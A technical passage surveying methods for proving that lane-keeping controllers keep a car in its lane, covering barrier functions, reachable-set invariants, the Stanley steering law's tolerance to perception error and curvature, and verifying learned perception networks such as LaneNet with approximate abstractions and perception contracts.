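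Xu, Grizzle and colleagues (2016), in *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control*, compute a controlled invariant set for a car at motorway speed. Their lane-keeping model includes tyre forces and has four state variables: offset, sideways velocity, heading error and turning rate. They limit the steering to a few degrees because they expect angles at such speeds to be much smaller than the car's physical limit of 35 degrees. Steering within this limit must be able to keep the car in the set at every speed in a chosen range and on every bend up to a chosen sharpness.

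They describe the set with a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the set and zero on its edge, so its sign is the opposite of B's. In every state, at least one permitted steering angle must satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The car may approach the edge, but it must slow its approach as h gets smaller. This rules out the x³ example, in which the point moves toward the barrier without slowing down.

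The search alternates between two sum-of-squares problems. It starts with a standard linear controller, scaled so that its output can't exceed the steering limit, and finds an initial function h for it. Each round then improves the controller with the shape of h fixed, and improves h with the controller fixed. The set defined by h never shrinks between rounds. Xu and colleagues discard the controller at the end because they need only h.

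An everyday controller proposes a steering angle, and if that angle violates the inequality, a small optimisation replaces it with the nearest one that satisfies it. The everyday controller can be a black box because the guarantee comes from h. Xu and colleagues tested this method together with adaptive cruise control in the vehicle simulator CarSim. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes an experiment in which a similar arrangement kept a small Khepera robot in its lane while it followed another robot.

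The guarantee covers only states where h is zero or positive. If the car is outside this set when the system switches on, we need a separate argument that the car will enter it. The guarantee also assumes that the steering is updated continuously, while a real controller holds each command until the next one.

### Reachable sets that stop growing

Software can also find an invariant by computing reachable sets, without a guess about the invariant's shape. It begins with the set of initial states, adds every state the car can reach in one step, and repeats. If a step adds nothing new, the set is a fixed point and therefore an inductive invariant. The only remaining check is that this set contains no unsafe states.

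For the small electric car, the published starting box reaches a fixed point at once, because the first step leads only to states already in the box. Suppose instead that the car starts within 1.2 m of the centre and within 5 degrees of the lane direction. If the software encloses each result in a box, the heading bound grows from 5 degrees to 5.9, 6.7 and 7.4. It approaches 10.9 degrees, the preferred angle at the edge, without ever reaching it, so the computation doesn't end. Program-analysis tools deal with this by widening, which means rounding a growing bound up. If the tool rounds the bound up to 11 degrees, the next step adds no new states and the proof is complete.

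Widening too far can make the proof fail. If the tool widens to 40 degrees, the box contains states at its edge from which the axle moves outward, and the offset bound starts to grow as well.

The same idea works backward for controlled invariant sets. The software begins with the whole lane and removes every state from which no steering command keeps the car inside. The first pass removes the state at 1.99 m and 60 degrees. Each later pass removes the states from which every command leads to a removed state, until a pass removes nothing. The remaining states form the largest controlled invariant set in the lane. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that used such fixed-point computations for adaptive cruise control. These computations are the most general option, but they usually require either linear equations or a division of the state space into cells, so the computation required rises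 steeply with the number of variables.

An automatically found invariant can be looser than one found by hand. Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues give a simple example in *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*. A quantity starts within 0.1 of 1 and always moves up or down at one unit per second, and every 0.1 s a controller sets its direction toward 1. They prove by hand that the interval from 0.9 to 1.1 is invariant, while a constraint-solving tool returns the interval from 0.8 to 1.2. Both invariants are correct, but the wider one could fail to prove a tight requirement.

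### Between control steps

The box proof covers the instants at which the car gets a new command. For the small electric car, the allowances worked out for the vehicle model also cover the time between commands. The discrete model can misplace the end of a step by up to 1.3 cm, but the axle moves at least 5.3 cm inward from the edge of the 1.2 m box, so it still ends the step inside. The model's heading is exact because the car turns at a constant rate while the steering is fixed. The axle can stray up to 3.2 mm outward during a step, so it is never more than 1.204 m from the lane centre. The 2.0 m box has no such margin at its worst corner and would need a more detailed argument.

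Wongpiromsarn and colleagues provide a general method, developed for Alice, an autonomous vehicle from the California Institute of Technology that competed in the qualifying event of the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge. Alice completed two of its three tasks. In the third, which involved left turns into traffic, it got stuck at a sharp corner, stuttering in the middle of an intersection, and nearly caused a collision. Thousands of hours of simulation and more than 300 miles of field tests had not revealed the fault.

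Their model, a periodically controlled hybrid automaton, combines continuous motion with separate events. The controller updates the steering at roughly regular intervals, with a known longest gap. Between updates the steering stays fixed and the car moves continuously, while new waypoints or brake commands may arrive at any time. To prove that a set is invariant, an engineer divides it, for each part of its boundary, into an inner region and the rest. The proof then has four conditions:

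1. If the controller computes its command outside the inner region, that command keeps the car from crossing this part of the boundary.
2. The inner region is at least some distance c from this part of the boundary.
3. After a command computed in the inner region, the state changes at a speed of at most b.
4. The longest gap between commands is at most c / b.

A car near the boundary therefore already has a suitable command, and a car further away gets a new one before it can reach the boundary. If the equations are polynomial, sum-of-squares software can check the first three conditions and find suitable values of c and b. As with barrier certificates, the first condition should require strictly inward motion at the boundary, but the printed version does not.

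Alice's invariant limits the deviation from the path, but Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that this limit alone is not inductive, for the same reason that the lane is not. They also limit the steering angle the controller computes, a weighted sum of deviation and heading error. This is the same pairing as V₁ and V₂.

A plain box would not have worked for Alice because the model measures deviation at the rear axle, whose sideways speed doesn't depend on the steering angle. If the car is at the edge of the box and points even slightly outward, no steering command can stop the rear axle from leaving immediately. The steering limit slants the set so that a car at the largest permitted deviation must be parallel to the path or pointing back toward it. The Stanley law can use a plain box because it controls the front axle.

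The invariant also sets upper and lower limits on the speed. The lower limit exists because Alice's software limited how quickly the steering could turn at low speed, to protect the steering system. The model replaces this with a simpler, more conservative rule that makes the maximum steering angle proportional to the speed, so a slow car may be unable to turn sharply enough to stay in the set. The proof therefore requires the braking system to start braking only above a certain speed and to release the brakes before the car becomes too slow to steer.

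Alice's path consists of straight segments, and both errors jump when the car passes a corner. A single invariant can't cover this jump unless the errors are inside it by some margin when the car reaches the corner. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues show that the car moves through a series of shrinking invariants as it drives along a segment, until the errors reach a lower limit. A longer segment leaves smaller errors at its end, so a sharper corner may follow it. From this they derive a condition on the length of each segment and the angle of the next corner, which the path planner must satisfy. New paths must also begin at the car's current position and roughly in its current direction.

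The proof explains the fault at the intersection. The planner commanded a sharp left turn while Alice was moving slowly, and the limit on the steering rate made the car stray from the path. The obstacle-avoidance software responded by braking, which slowed the car again, and the cycle repeated. Larger invariants allow sharper corners but require the brakes to act only at higher speeds, and Alice's settings had allowed both sharp corners and braking at low speed. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues conclude that the design was sound but the parameters were badly chosen. In simulation, the car made a sharp left turn when the path met their condition and stuttered again when it did not.

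An invariant can also be checked while the car is driving. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, a barrier certificate marks the states from which a simple backup controller can keep the system safe. Before each decision period, the software computes which states the main controller could reach by the end of that period. If any of them might be outside the certified set, the backup takes over. The computation covers only one period, so its overestimate of the reachable states has little time to grow. The method's two test cases are a water-tank pump and a car that obeys stop signs.

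## How much perception error and road curvature the steering law tolerates

The box proof for the small electric car assumes exact percepts and a straight road. When perception is wrong, the car no longer returns to the lane centre, but an engineer can calculate how far from the centre it ends up. A bend disturbs the heading instead of the offset and uses up part of the steering range.

### Where the car settles

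Suppose perception reports a cross-track error of d + e_d and a heading error of ψ + e_ψ, where d and ψ are the true values. To keep the names apart, call e_d the distance error and e_ψ the angle error. With the reported values, the Stanley law gives:

δ = ψ + e_ψ + arctan(K(d + e_d) / v_f)

The true heading error still cancels, as it does in the stability proof:

rate of change of d = −v_f sin(e_ψ + arctan(K(d + e_d) / v_f))

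If both errors are constant, the car drifts until the right-hand side is zero, which happens at:

d = −e_d − (v_f / K) tan e_ψ

At worst, both errors push the car the same way, and it settles |e_d| + (v_f / K) tan |e_ψ| from the lane centre.

A distance error therefore shifts the car sideways by the same distance. The shift from an angle error scales with v_f / K, the distance ahead at which the front wheel is aimed, which is 6.2 m for the small electric car. An error of one degree shifts the car 0.11 m, and an error of five degrees shifts it 0.54 m. The car approaches this offset with a time constant of just over two seconds and ends up parallel to the lane with its wheels straight.

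The cost of an angle error grows with speed. At 28 m/s with the same gain, one degree would cost about 1.1 m, if the kinematic model still held. Raising K to 4.5 per second would bring this back to 0.11 m, but the steering may be too slow for such a gain. If the wheels follow their command with a first-order lag of time constant τ, the linearised equations are stable only if

τ < 1/K + L/v_f

At 28 m/s and K = 4.5 per second, the lag limit is 0.28 s, so a car with the 0.4 s lag used earlier would swing from side to side with growing amplitude.

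The faulty controller that Saeed and colleagues tested shows the same trade-off on a 1/10-scale car. At 0.4 m/s, its excessive gain would reduce the lateral offset caused by a five-degree angle error from 4.4 cm to 1.1 cm. But a 1 cm jump in the reported offset would turn the wheels by 4.6 degrees instead of 1.1.

### An invariant box for bounded errors

Real errors vary, so a proof needs limits on them. Suppose the distance error is never larger than E_d and the angle error never larger than E_ψ, but either may take any value within its limit at every step. The box |d| ≤ D, |ψ| ≤ Ψ is inductive for the small car if:

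1. E_d + (v_f / K) tan E_ψ ≤ D
2. E_ψ + arctan(K(D + E_d) / v_f) ≤ Ψ
3. Ψ ≤ δ_max

The first condition ensures that a car at the edge of the box doesn't move outward, even when both errors make it seem closer to the centre or better aligned than it is. The second does the same for the heading. The third covers saturation by ensuring that full lock can always turn the front wheels at least parallel to the lane.

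For errors of up to 0.3 m and 5 degrees, the first condition requires D to be at least 0.844 m, so D = 0.9 m is enough. In the second condition, the arctangent is 10.9 degrees, so Ψ must be at least 15.9 degrees. The box |y| ≤ 0.9 m with headings up to 16 degrees is therefore inductive, and the front axle always stays at least 1.1 m inside the 2.0 m boundary. No proof can give an offset bound below 0.844 m, because constant errors of this size move the car to that offset.

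This box leaves little margin for error in the discrete model. At its edge, under the worst errors, the axle moves inward by only 2.5 mm per step, while the Euler method can misplace it by 1.3 cm. A box of 1.2 m and 18.6 degrees also meets the conditions and contains the published starting set. At the edge of that box, the axle moves inward by at least 1.5 cm.

The conditions also determine how much of each error the design can tolerate. The table shows the largest angle error, rounded down, for which some box works. The last column uses the assumed body dimensions and requires all four corners to be in the lane at every control step.

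| Distance error up to | Angle error, front axle within 2.0 m | Angle error, whole car in lane |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 17.4° | 5.8° |
| 0.1 m | 16.6° | 4.9° |
| 0.3 m | 14.9° | 3.0° |
| 0.5 m | 13.2° | 1.2° |

Errors of 0.3 m and 5 degrees thus pass easily under the research definition but fail under the stricter one. The box fails because it includes a car that is far from the centre and points steeply back toward it, with its tail over the line. A slanted set, like the one used for Alice, could leave out that corner of the box and tolerate larger errors. The failure does not show that the car would cross the line. A car parallel to the lane and 0.844 m from the centre still has 20 cm between its side and the line.

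### What a bend disturbs

A bend changes the equation for ψ but not the one for d. If perception is exact and steering is instant and unsaturated, a front axle on the lane centre stays there, even if the road goes from straight to curved without a transition.

The heading error settles when the front wheels turn the car at the same rate as the lane curves, which happens at sin δ = κL. On a bend tighter than the small car's full-lock radius of 3.05 m, the steering saturates and the front axle drifts toward the outside of the bend.

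In a bend, the rear axle follows a tighter circle than the front axle around the same centre. The line from that centre to the rear axle is perpendicular to the car's body, so the two radii and the wheelbase L form a right-angled triangle. If the front axle's circle has radius R, the rear axle's has radius √(R² − L²), which is smaller by roughly L² / (2R). The body near the rear axle therefore runs closer to the inside of the bend, while the outer front corner runs closer to the outside.

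| Radius of bend | Steering angle | Rear axle's shift inward | Room on the inside | Room on the outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0° | 0 cm | 1.05 m | 1.05 m |
| 50 m | 2.0° | 3 cm | 1.02 m | 1.03 m |
| 20 m | 5.0° | 8 cm | 0.97 m | 1.01 m |
| 10 m | 10.1° | 15 cm | 0.90 m | 0.97 m |
| 6 m | 17.0° | 26 cm | 0.79 m | 0.94 m |

Perception errors and curvature compete for the same steering range. For a bend in either direction, with κ as the size of its curvature, the second condition for the box becomes:

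E_ψ + arctan(K(D + E_d) / v_f) + arcsin(κL / (1 − κD)) ≤ Ψ

With errors of up to 0.3 m and 5 degrees and D = 1.2 m, the left-hand side stays below the steering limit on bends with a radius of 7.5 m or more. This assumes that the steering updates continuously. A proof for 0.1 s steps would also have to allow for the lane curving away during each step.

Curvature can also cause perception error. The law uses the direction of the lane beside the front axle, but a camera captures the road ahead. Even if perception measures the lane's direction correctly, reporting the direction 5 m further on produces an angle error of 0.1 rad, or 5.7 degrees, on a bend of 50 m radius. The car then settles 0.62 m toward the inside of the bend, which is twenty times the inward shift of the rear axle on the same bend.

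Slow steering makes sudden changes of curvature harder to follow. Gupta and colleagues assume a path made of clothoids, curves whose curvature changes steadily along their length, so the required turning rate never jumps. Seiffer, Frey and Gauterin (2023), in *Pragmatic and Effective Enhancements for Stanley Path-Tracking Controller by Considering System Delay*, instead add a term for the path's curvature to the steering law. They take that curvature from a point further along the path, so the controller sends the command before the car reaches the bend.

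### A published analysis of bends and noise together

Li and Mitra (2023) presented *Safety of the Stanley Controller with Curved Lanes and Noisy Perception* at the 2023 IEEE Conference on Decision and Control. In a master's thesis of the same title, Li (2023) notes that the original analysis of the Stanley law covered straight roads and that no analysis was available for general curved lanes with perception errors. Li provides tracking guarantees for that case, tests the theory in simulation, and relates the choice of design parameters to speed, lane curvature and sensor limits.

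The guarantees rest partly on Lyapunov theory, which uses an error function that decreases as the system moves, like the functions tried for the box proof. With a persistent perception error, such a function can decrease only until the car is near its target, so the proof bounds the deviation but does not show that it vanishes.

The other is entropy estimation. Estimation entropy is the number of bits per second that an observer needs to keep its estimate of a system's state within a chosen accuracy. If nearby states can separate exponentially at a rate λ, an estimate's error may double every ln 2 / λ seconds, and halving it again takes one bit for each of the n state variables. The observer therefore needs at most about nλ / ln 2 bits per second. *State Estimation of Continuous-time Dynamical Systems with Uncertain Inputs with Bounded Variation* (2020) derives this bound for systems without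 inputs and adds bits for unknown inputs, with more for inputs that can change quickly. For a lane-keeping car, the curvature of the road ahead could be such an input.

Li also drops the original law's assumption of constant speed, and derives a speed profile that reduces both deviations and the time to complete the track. Controlling speed may help because, in the settling formula with a fixed gain, halving the speed halves the offset that an angle error causes.

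### Errors that persist

The box allows any sequence of errors within the limits, including the worst one. Proofs about probability usually also need an assumption about how errors in successive images are related, and it is convenient to assume they are independent. That assumption doesn't suit the small car, which moves only 28 cm between images, so a shadow, a worn line or a crooked camera mount will affect many images in a row.

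The difference is large. A common model of persistent error is the first-order Gauss-Markov process, in which each error is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus new noise. The table shows the effect of such errors in the small car's linearised equations, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees for the angle error and 0.2 m for the distance error. The correlation time is the time an error takes to fade to about 37% of its size.

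| Correlation time | Offset from angle errors | Offset from distance errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent at every step | 3.3 cm | 3.0 cm |
| 1 s | 12 cm | 11 cm |
| 10 s | 20 cm | 18 cm |
| Constant | 22 cm | 20 cm |

The offsets are also standard deviations. Independent errors mostly cancel because the car responds too slowly to follow them. With both kinds of error together, the 1.05 m of room beside a centred car equals 23 standard deviations if the errors are independent and 4 if they last for about 10 s. A proof that assumed independence would give a negligible risk in both cases.

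The 2-degree and 0.2 m figures come from Kigotho, Rife and Wassaf, in *Lane-Keeping Safety and Time Correlation of Navigation Errors*. They simulated a vehicle that used satellite and inertial navigation, with a camera or lidar to improve its lateral positioning, and set the correlation time of the navigation errors to 10 s. The vehicle drove 1,000 times along a straight road, round a half-circle of 10 m radius and onto another straight. It used a simple linear controller, not the Stanley law.

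The vehicle held its heading more accurately than its sensor measured it, with a standard deviation of 0.45 degrees on the straight and 0.97 degrees on the bend. Kigotho and colleagues explain that a wrong heading soon moves the vehicle sideways, and the controller responds when the position sensor detects this movement. The settling formula describes the extreme case, in which the heading recovers completely and the angle error leaves a sideways offset.

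On the bend, the vehicle's sideways errors nearly doubled. The navigation system's estimate of position along the road was much less certain, with a standard deviation of 1.5 m, and on a curve part of that uncertainty turns into sideways error. At the start of the bend, the heading's standard deviation rose to 6.45 degrees because the vehicle often began to turn too early or too late. Kigotho and colleagues expect a real vehicle to do better, since it may recognise features of the corner. A camera that measures the distance to visible lane lines would also avoid much of the problem, because that measurement doesn't depend on how far along a map the car is.

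They suggest that an integral term might reduce the steady offset, but warn against tuning the controller too closely to one situation. In the Stanley law, a term that accumulates the perceived offset would keep adjusting the steering until that offset is zero. This would remove the effect of a constant angle error, but the full distance error would remain because the car would be following the perceived centre.

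### Errors that someone induces

People can also cause perception errors deliberately by marking the road. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, cite a demonstration that a specially designed patch on the road can lead vehicles out of their lane. They point out that such studies mostly concern the perception network and give no formal bound for the whole vehicle.

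An induced error makes a lane-keeping proof more difficult than noise does, because it can persist and always act in the same direction. A simple plausibility check helps only a little. The small car's true offset can't change by more than 28 cm between images, so software can reject larger jumps, but an error that grows by a few centimetres per image passes the check.

Wang and colleagues' method works forward from the image. It assumes a limit on how much a disturbance can change the input, and calculates the range of outputs the network could then produce. This range limits the error in the estimated state. The software then computes the reachable set one step at a time, and at each step enlarges it by the effect of the worst estimation error on the controller. For the small car at small angles, an offset bound D becomes

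0.955 D + 0.045 E_d + 0.28 E_ψ

after one step, with E_ψ in radians. Repeating this brings the bound to E_d + 6.2 E_ψ, which is the settling formula again.

Bounding the network's error is the difficult part. Wang and colleagues demonstrated the output calculation on small networks that judge whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. One network's outputs ranged from −0.09 to 1.19, and its error bounds averaged about 0.1 in each direction and reached 0.29 for the worst image. The calculation also assumes that the network makes no error on undisturbed images. A patch that completely changes part of the image may exceed any input limit small enough to give a useful bound.

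They also describe the opposite task of starting from the controller and finding the largest estimation error it can tolerate. The error budget gives this limit for the Stanley law without using any information about the network. Checking whether a particular camera and network stay within the budget requires measurement.

### Designing the controller for uncertain perception

An engineer can also design the controller around the expected errors instead of checking a fixed steering law. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* does this for a system with known linear dynamics and a learned map from camera images to part of the state, such as the vehicle's position. It measures the map's error at densely spaced states and assumes that both the map and the process that generates the images are smooth, so the error can't grow much between samples. For example, if the error changes by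 at most 0.5 m per metre of offset and the samples are 10 cm apart, the error at any offset between them is at most 2.5 cm larger than at the nearest sample. The method uses such bounds to construct a safe set and a robust controller.

Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for a car that moves slightly sideways on an unchanged road, but it doesn't account for changes in the road's appearance after the engineer collected the samples, such as a new patch or a shadow covering one of the lines.

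A newer approach treats the shape of the road as uncertain. In *Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision*, Trisovic, Carron and Zeilinger (2025) start from the fact that curvature appears in the equations of motion in lane coordinates. A wrong estimate of the road therefore acts like a wrong parameter in the vehicle model, a problem control engineers already have methods for.

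One control system fits a smooth curvature profile to centreline points from a depth camera. It then varies the fitted parameters to produce a varied set of possible roads, all within a calibrated distance of the best estimate. A predictive controller looks for one sequence of commands that keeps the car inside the boundaries of every road in the set. In simulation, the car kept to the road boundaries better than with a controller that used only the best estimate.

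Trisovic and colleagues give no formal guarantee, because the true road may differ from all the samples. They mention an alternative that computes safe sets for the worst-case curvature, which provides a guarantee but makes the car drive very cautiously. They also assume that the car's position and direction are known exactly, so the angle errors considered above would have to be added.

In their view, a controller can ignore errors in the estimated road when these are small compared with the road's width, as is typical on well-marked highways. For a controller like the Stanley law, that comparison is incomplete because it omits speed. With a fixed gain, even a small angle error, such as one degree, causes a position error that grows in proportion to speed, and cars drive fastest on highways.

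## Replacing the perception network with a simple model that can be verified

A network's errors depend on where the car is in the lane, and so do the errors the controller can tolerate. Hsieh and colleagues therefore replace the camera and LaneNet with a model, M, whose error limits vary with the state, unlike a fixed budget such as 0.3 m and 5 degrees. M gives a set of percepts for each state, and the proof must hold for every percept in the set.

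If LaneNet's percept always lay in M's set, every invariant proved with M would also hold for the loop with LaneNet. Hsieh and colleagues call a model with this property an abstraction. Nobody can prove that M is one, because no formula describes every image the camera might take. The researchers instead construct M so that the loop containing it is safe, then measure how often LaneNet's percepts fall inside M's sets. The 2021 version of the study called M an abstraction, while the 2022 version calls it an approximate abstraction of perception and adds confidence bounds and simulated drives.

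### Building the model

The algorithm starts from an invariant that holds with perfect perception. For the car, this is the condition that V₃, the norm of the true cross-track and heading errors, doesn't rise in the next step. The construction has four steps:

1. Divide the published starting box, with offsets up to 1.2 m and headings up to 15 degrees, into rectangular cells.
2. In each cell, run LaneNet on images with known true percepts, and use linear regression to fit a map from true to perceived values. The map is Az + b, where z is the true percept, A is a two-by-two matrix and b is a constant shift.
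3. Find the smallest distance from Az + b to a percept that would make V₃ rise, over all states in the cell. M's set is a disc around Az + b with a radius just below this distance.
4. Translate M into C, combine it with the code for the controller and the car, and check the result with CBMC.

The data determine the centre of each disc and the safety requirement determines its size. The linear map allows for bias. If LaneNet always places the car 5 cm too far left in some cell, the disc moves 5 cm left and doesn't have to grow.

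Step 3 is an optimisation problem, which Hsieh and colleagues solve with Gurobi. Gurobi returns an approximate minimum and a bound on its error, and the algorithm subtracts the bound so that the result is no larger than the true minimum. If no percept can break the invariant, the radius is infinite and M accepts every percept.

For example, in one cell the small electric car is 0.9 to 1.2 m left of the centre and points 12 to 15 degrees further left. If the linear map is exact, the disc surrounds the true percept, and the state that tolerates the least error is the corner at 0.9 m and 12 degrees. The correct command there is 20.2 degrees to the right, and V₃ rises if the car steers less than 10.7 degrees to the right. The nearest percept that causes this is 0.16 from the true one, so M accepts heading errors up to about 9.4 degrees or distance errors up to 16 cm.

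The distance limit is much stricter than necessary. If the heading were perceived exactly, the controller could tolerate a distance error of 1.04 m in this state. The disc does not allow errors that large because, like V₃, it weights one metre the same as one radian. Dividing distances by 6.2 m, which is how far ahead the Stanley law aims, would turn the disc into an ellipse that allows distance errors up to about 0.7 m and heading errors up to 6.7 degrees. Hsieh and colleagues note that their method also works with other norms and scalings.

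In the C program, M is a function with a contract. Its precondition is that the state lies in one of the cells, and its postcondition is that the returned percept lies in that cell's disc. CBMC treats the percept as an arbitrary value that satisfies the postcondition, so a single check covers every percept in the disc. The check succeeded for all the models, which confirms the optimisation result for the program itself, including its use of atan2.

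### The experiment with LaneNet

Hsieh and colleagues used the robot simulator Gazebo to generate images of straight roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. They drew states uniformly from each cell and collected at least 300 images per cell. They tried grids of 40, 80 and 160 cells, with eight columns across the lane and 5, 10 or 20 rows of headings. Computing M took 7 to 10 seconds per cell and at most 22.5 minutes for a full model.

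The results don't cover bends. Lee measures the uncertainty of a different vision system at high speed on sharp bends in the racing simulator TORCS, but uses this measurement to evaluate a predictive controller, not to build a model like M.

The main result is a map of precision. The precision of a cell is the probability that LaneNet's percept lies in M's disc, for a state and an environment drawn at random from a chosen distribution. The fraction of test images that pass is an estimate of it. Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound that holds with probability at least 1 − q:

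precision ≥ measured fraction − √(ln(1/q) / 2N)

With N = 300 images and q = 0.1, the amount subtracted is 0.062. A measured 95% therefore gives a lower bound of 88.8% at 90% confidence.

This confidence applies to one cell at a time. Across 160 cells, as many as 16 such claims could be wrong on average. For 90% confidence in all of them together, q must be 0.1/160 for each cell, which raises the amount subtracted to 0.11. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a looser bound than necessary when nearly every image passes. If all 300 pass, it gives a bound of 93.8%, while an exact binomial calculation gives 99.2%.

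### Ninety percent of images is not ninety percent of trips

Several cells in the finest partition had a measured precision above 90%. In their introduction, Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the whole system is safe in those parts of the state space because M is "likely to be an exact abstraction" there. This doesn't follow, because an exact abstraction would have a precision of 100%.

The small electric car processes ten images per second. If each percept independently had a 90% chance of lying in M's disc, the chance that all of them did would be 35% over one second and 4% over three seconds. A ten-minute trip has 6,000 images. For a 99% chance that every percept on the trip lies in the disc, the precision would have to be about 99.9998%, and demonstrating that at 90% confidence would take about 1.4 million test images without a failure.

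Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only a guide. An exception means that the proof no longer applies, not that the car leaves its lane. V₃ may rise only slightly, and the next percept may correct it, so low precision is weak evidence of danger.

Precision also depends on how the test states were chosen. Hsieh and colleagues sampled each cell evenly, but a car that keeps its lane well spends most of its time near the centre. They warn against reading precision as the probability that the system is safe, since nobody knows how their simulated distribution relates to the one the car will encounter.

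### Why precision is lowest in the middle of the lane

All the maps for V₃ show a group of cells with very low precision around the lane centre, where the car should be safest. This happens because V₃ must never rise. A car that is exactly centred and parallel to the lane has V₃ = 0, so any steering makes V₃ rise. Any cell that contains this state therefore has a radius of zero, however small the cell is.

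Nearby states tolerate only slightly more perception error. If the small car is 5 cm left of the centre and parallel to the lane, the correct command is 0.46 degrees to the right. An error of half a degree in the perceived heading turns this into a command to the left, and V₃ rises. The percept then counts as a failure, even though the car is in no danger. If LaneNet's average percept in a cell also makes V₃ rise, M's set is empty and the precision is zero by definition.

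The maps also have pale corners, where the car is near the edge and points outward, and these reflect a real weakness. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with the same car and network, reports that LaneNet often fails when the car is at the edge and its camera faces away from the centre, and that the controller then steers the car off the road. The paper describes the system with its current network as "evidently not safe".

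Elsewhere, precision improved with smaller cells, because a linear map fits a small region better and the radius no longer has to be large enough for a distant worst-case state. Precision also improved when the test images showed only two-lane roads, because LaneNet's percepts varied less.

Small cells are hard to scale to percepts with more variables, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hsieh and colleagues also tried dividing the states into 32 parts, using four quadrants and eight bands of V₃. With four variables, a grid with ten intervals per variable would have 10,000 cells, while 16 sign combinations and eight bands would give 128 parts. The maps for the 32-part partition have the same pale centre and corners.

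### The barrier variant

Hsieh and colleagues removed the failure in the centre by replacing the requirement that V₃ never rises with the barrier condition V₃ ≤ 1.27. The pale cells there disappeared, but the pale corners remained.

For most cells, this improvement does not depend on LaneNet. If the car is within 0.9 m of the centre and 15 degrees of the lane direction, V₃ is at most 0.94. The car travels 28 cm in a step and turns by at most 5.3 degrees, so V₃ can't exceed 1.24 after the step, whatever the controller does. No percept can break the condition, so the radius is infinite in six of the eight columns, and even a network that produced random numbers would have a precision of 100% there.

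Accepting any percept for one step is reasonable when the car has plenty of room. But the proof then depends on the following steps, and the checked cells are too small for those.

### Whether the checked cells are enough

If V₃ never rises, the induction can use the level set V₃ ≤ 1.228, the smallest that contains the starting box. This set includes headings up to 70 degrees for a car at the lane centre, and the barrier's level set includes those up to 73 degrees. The cells lie inside the level set but stop at 15 degrees and fill only a small part of it, so M is undefined for most of the states that the induction has to cover.

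The gap matters because M allows the car to leave the cells. Suppose the car is 1.2 m left of the centre and points 15 degrees back toward it. The correct steering command is 4.1 degrees to the left. If the linear map is exact, M's disc in this cell has a radius of 0.17 and includes percepts that steer the car 5.8 degrees to the right. After one step, V₃ has fallen from 1.228 to 1.135, as required, but the heading is 15.9 degrees and the car is outside every cell.

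In the barrier variant, the car can start at the lane centre and still leave the cells. M accepts any percept at the lane centre, including one that commands full lock. The heading then changes at 52.5 degrees per second and passes 15 degrees after three steps. A CBMC check of several consecutive steps would expose both problems, because M's precondition would fail as soon as the car left the cells.

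These examples show that checking one step from each cell doesn't complete the proof, not that the car would leave its lane. Extending the cells to 70 degrees would require LaneNet to work on images that barely show the car's lane. A better remedy is to use a box as the invariant and require that the car stay in it.

The starting box would work, but it leaves little room for error. At the corner just described, a heading error of 4.1 degrees is enough to turn the car out of the box. The wider box from the error budget, with headings up to 18.6 degrees, tolerates combined errors of 0.3 m and 5 degrees. Using it would require images and cells for the additional headings.

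### Simulated drives and the crop-row robot

Hsieh and colleagues also drove the simulated car with M in place of LaneNet. They used the coarsest model, with 40 cells, and at each step passed the controller a random percept from M's set. They made 50 runs of three seconds each, from random starting points 0.6 to 0.9 m from the centre and within 3 degrees of the lane direction. For comparison, they repeated the runs with LaneNet and with perfect perception.

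On average, V₃ followed nearly the same course with M as with LaneNet, and both differed from the runs with perfect perception. M therefore reproduces LaneNet's typical behaviour. The experiment is less informative about safety, because random percepts tend to cancel out, while a proof has to cover the worst sequence of them. The starting points also avoid the corners where LaneNet performs badly.

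Their second case is the farm robot. Its perception system, CropFollow, uses a different network, ResNet-18. The images cover three growth stages of corn and two of tobacco. The researchers divided the robot's states into 25, 100 or 400 cells. Again, precision rose with smaller cells and was low around the states where the controller should barely steer.

The robot's case is easier in one respect, because its controller turns at full rate whenever the combined error exceeds 1.4 degrees. In most cells, the percept therefore only has to give the correct direction to turn. The method doesn't involve examining LaneNet's internal design, and its success with two networks and two vehicle models shows that it doesn't depend on that design.

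### Perception contracts

Astorga and colleagues replace the discs with logical formulas. A perception contract is a condition on the true and perceived values that guarantees the controller preserves the invariant. They also want the contract to accept every harmless percept in the training data, which a disc often can't do.

Two programs build the contract together. A learner builds a decision tree that separates harmless percepts from harmful ones. A checker, again based on Gurobi, searches for a percept that the tree accepts but that breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the learner adds it to the harmful examples and builds a new tree. In the lane-keeping experiments, this took 6 to 31 rounds on average.

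One of their contracts covers a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre and points roughly 6 to 9 degrees back toward it. Its main branch accepts a percept if

e_d + e_ψ < 0.163 and e_ψ < 0.132

where e_d is the distance error in metres and e_ψ is the angle error in radians. The second limit is 7.6 degrees. Positive errors make the controller steer further left, away from the centre. Negative errors have no limit, because they steer the car toward the centre. A disc would have to exclude large errors in both directions.

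Astorga and colleagues trained the contracts on 24,144 pairs of true and perceived values, with a time step of 0.05 s. They divided the states into 40 regions and called a region safe if every training percept in it was harmless. They relaxed the invariant so that V₃ may rise as long as it stays at or below 1.0. At a constant speed of 2.8 m/s, they found contracts for 38 regions, including all 30 safe ones. When they allowed any speed between 2.5 and 3.0 m/s and used a richer set of formulas, they found contracts for all 40.

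They then compared contracts with discs, training both on one type of road and testing on three.

| | Contracts based on the errors | Discs |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with a result | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Average time per region | 94 s | 5 s |
| Harmless training percepts accepted, safe regions | 100% | 94.7% |
| Harmless training percepts accepted, other regions | 100% | 50.9% |
| Correct on test data, safe regions | 99.9% | 96.4% |
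| Correct on test data, other regions | 96.4% | 56.8% |

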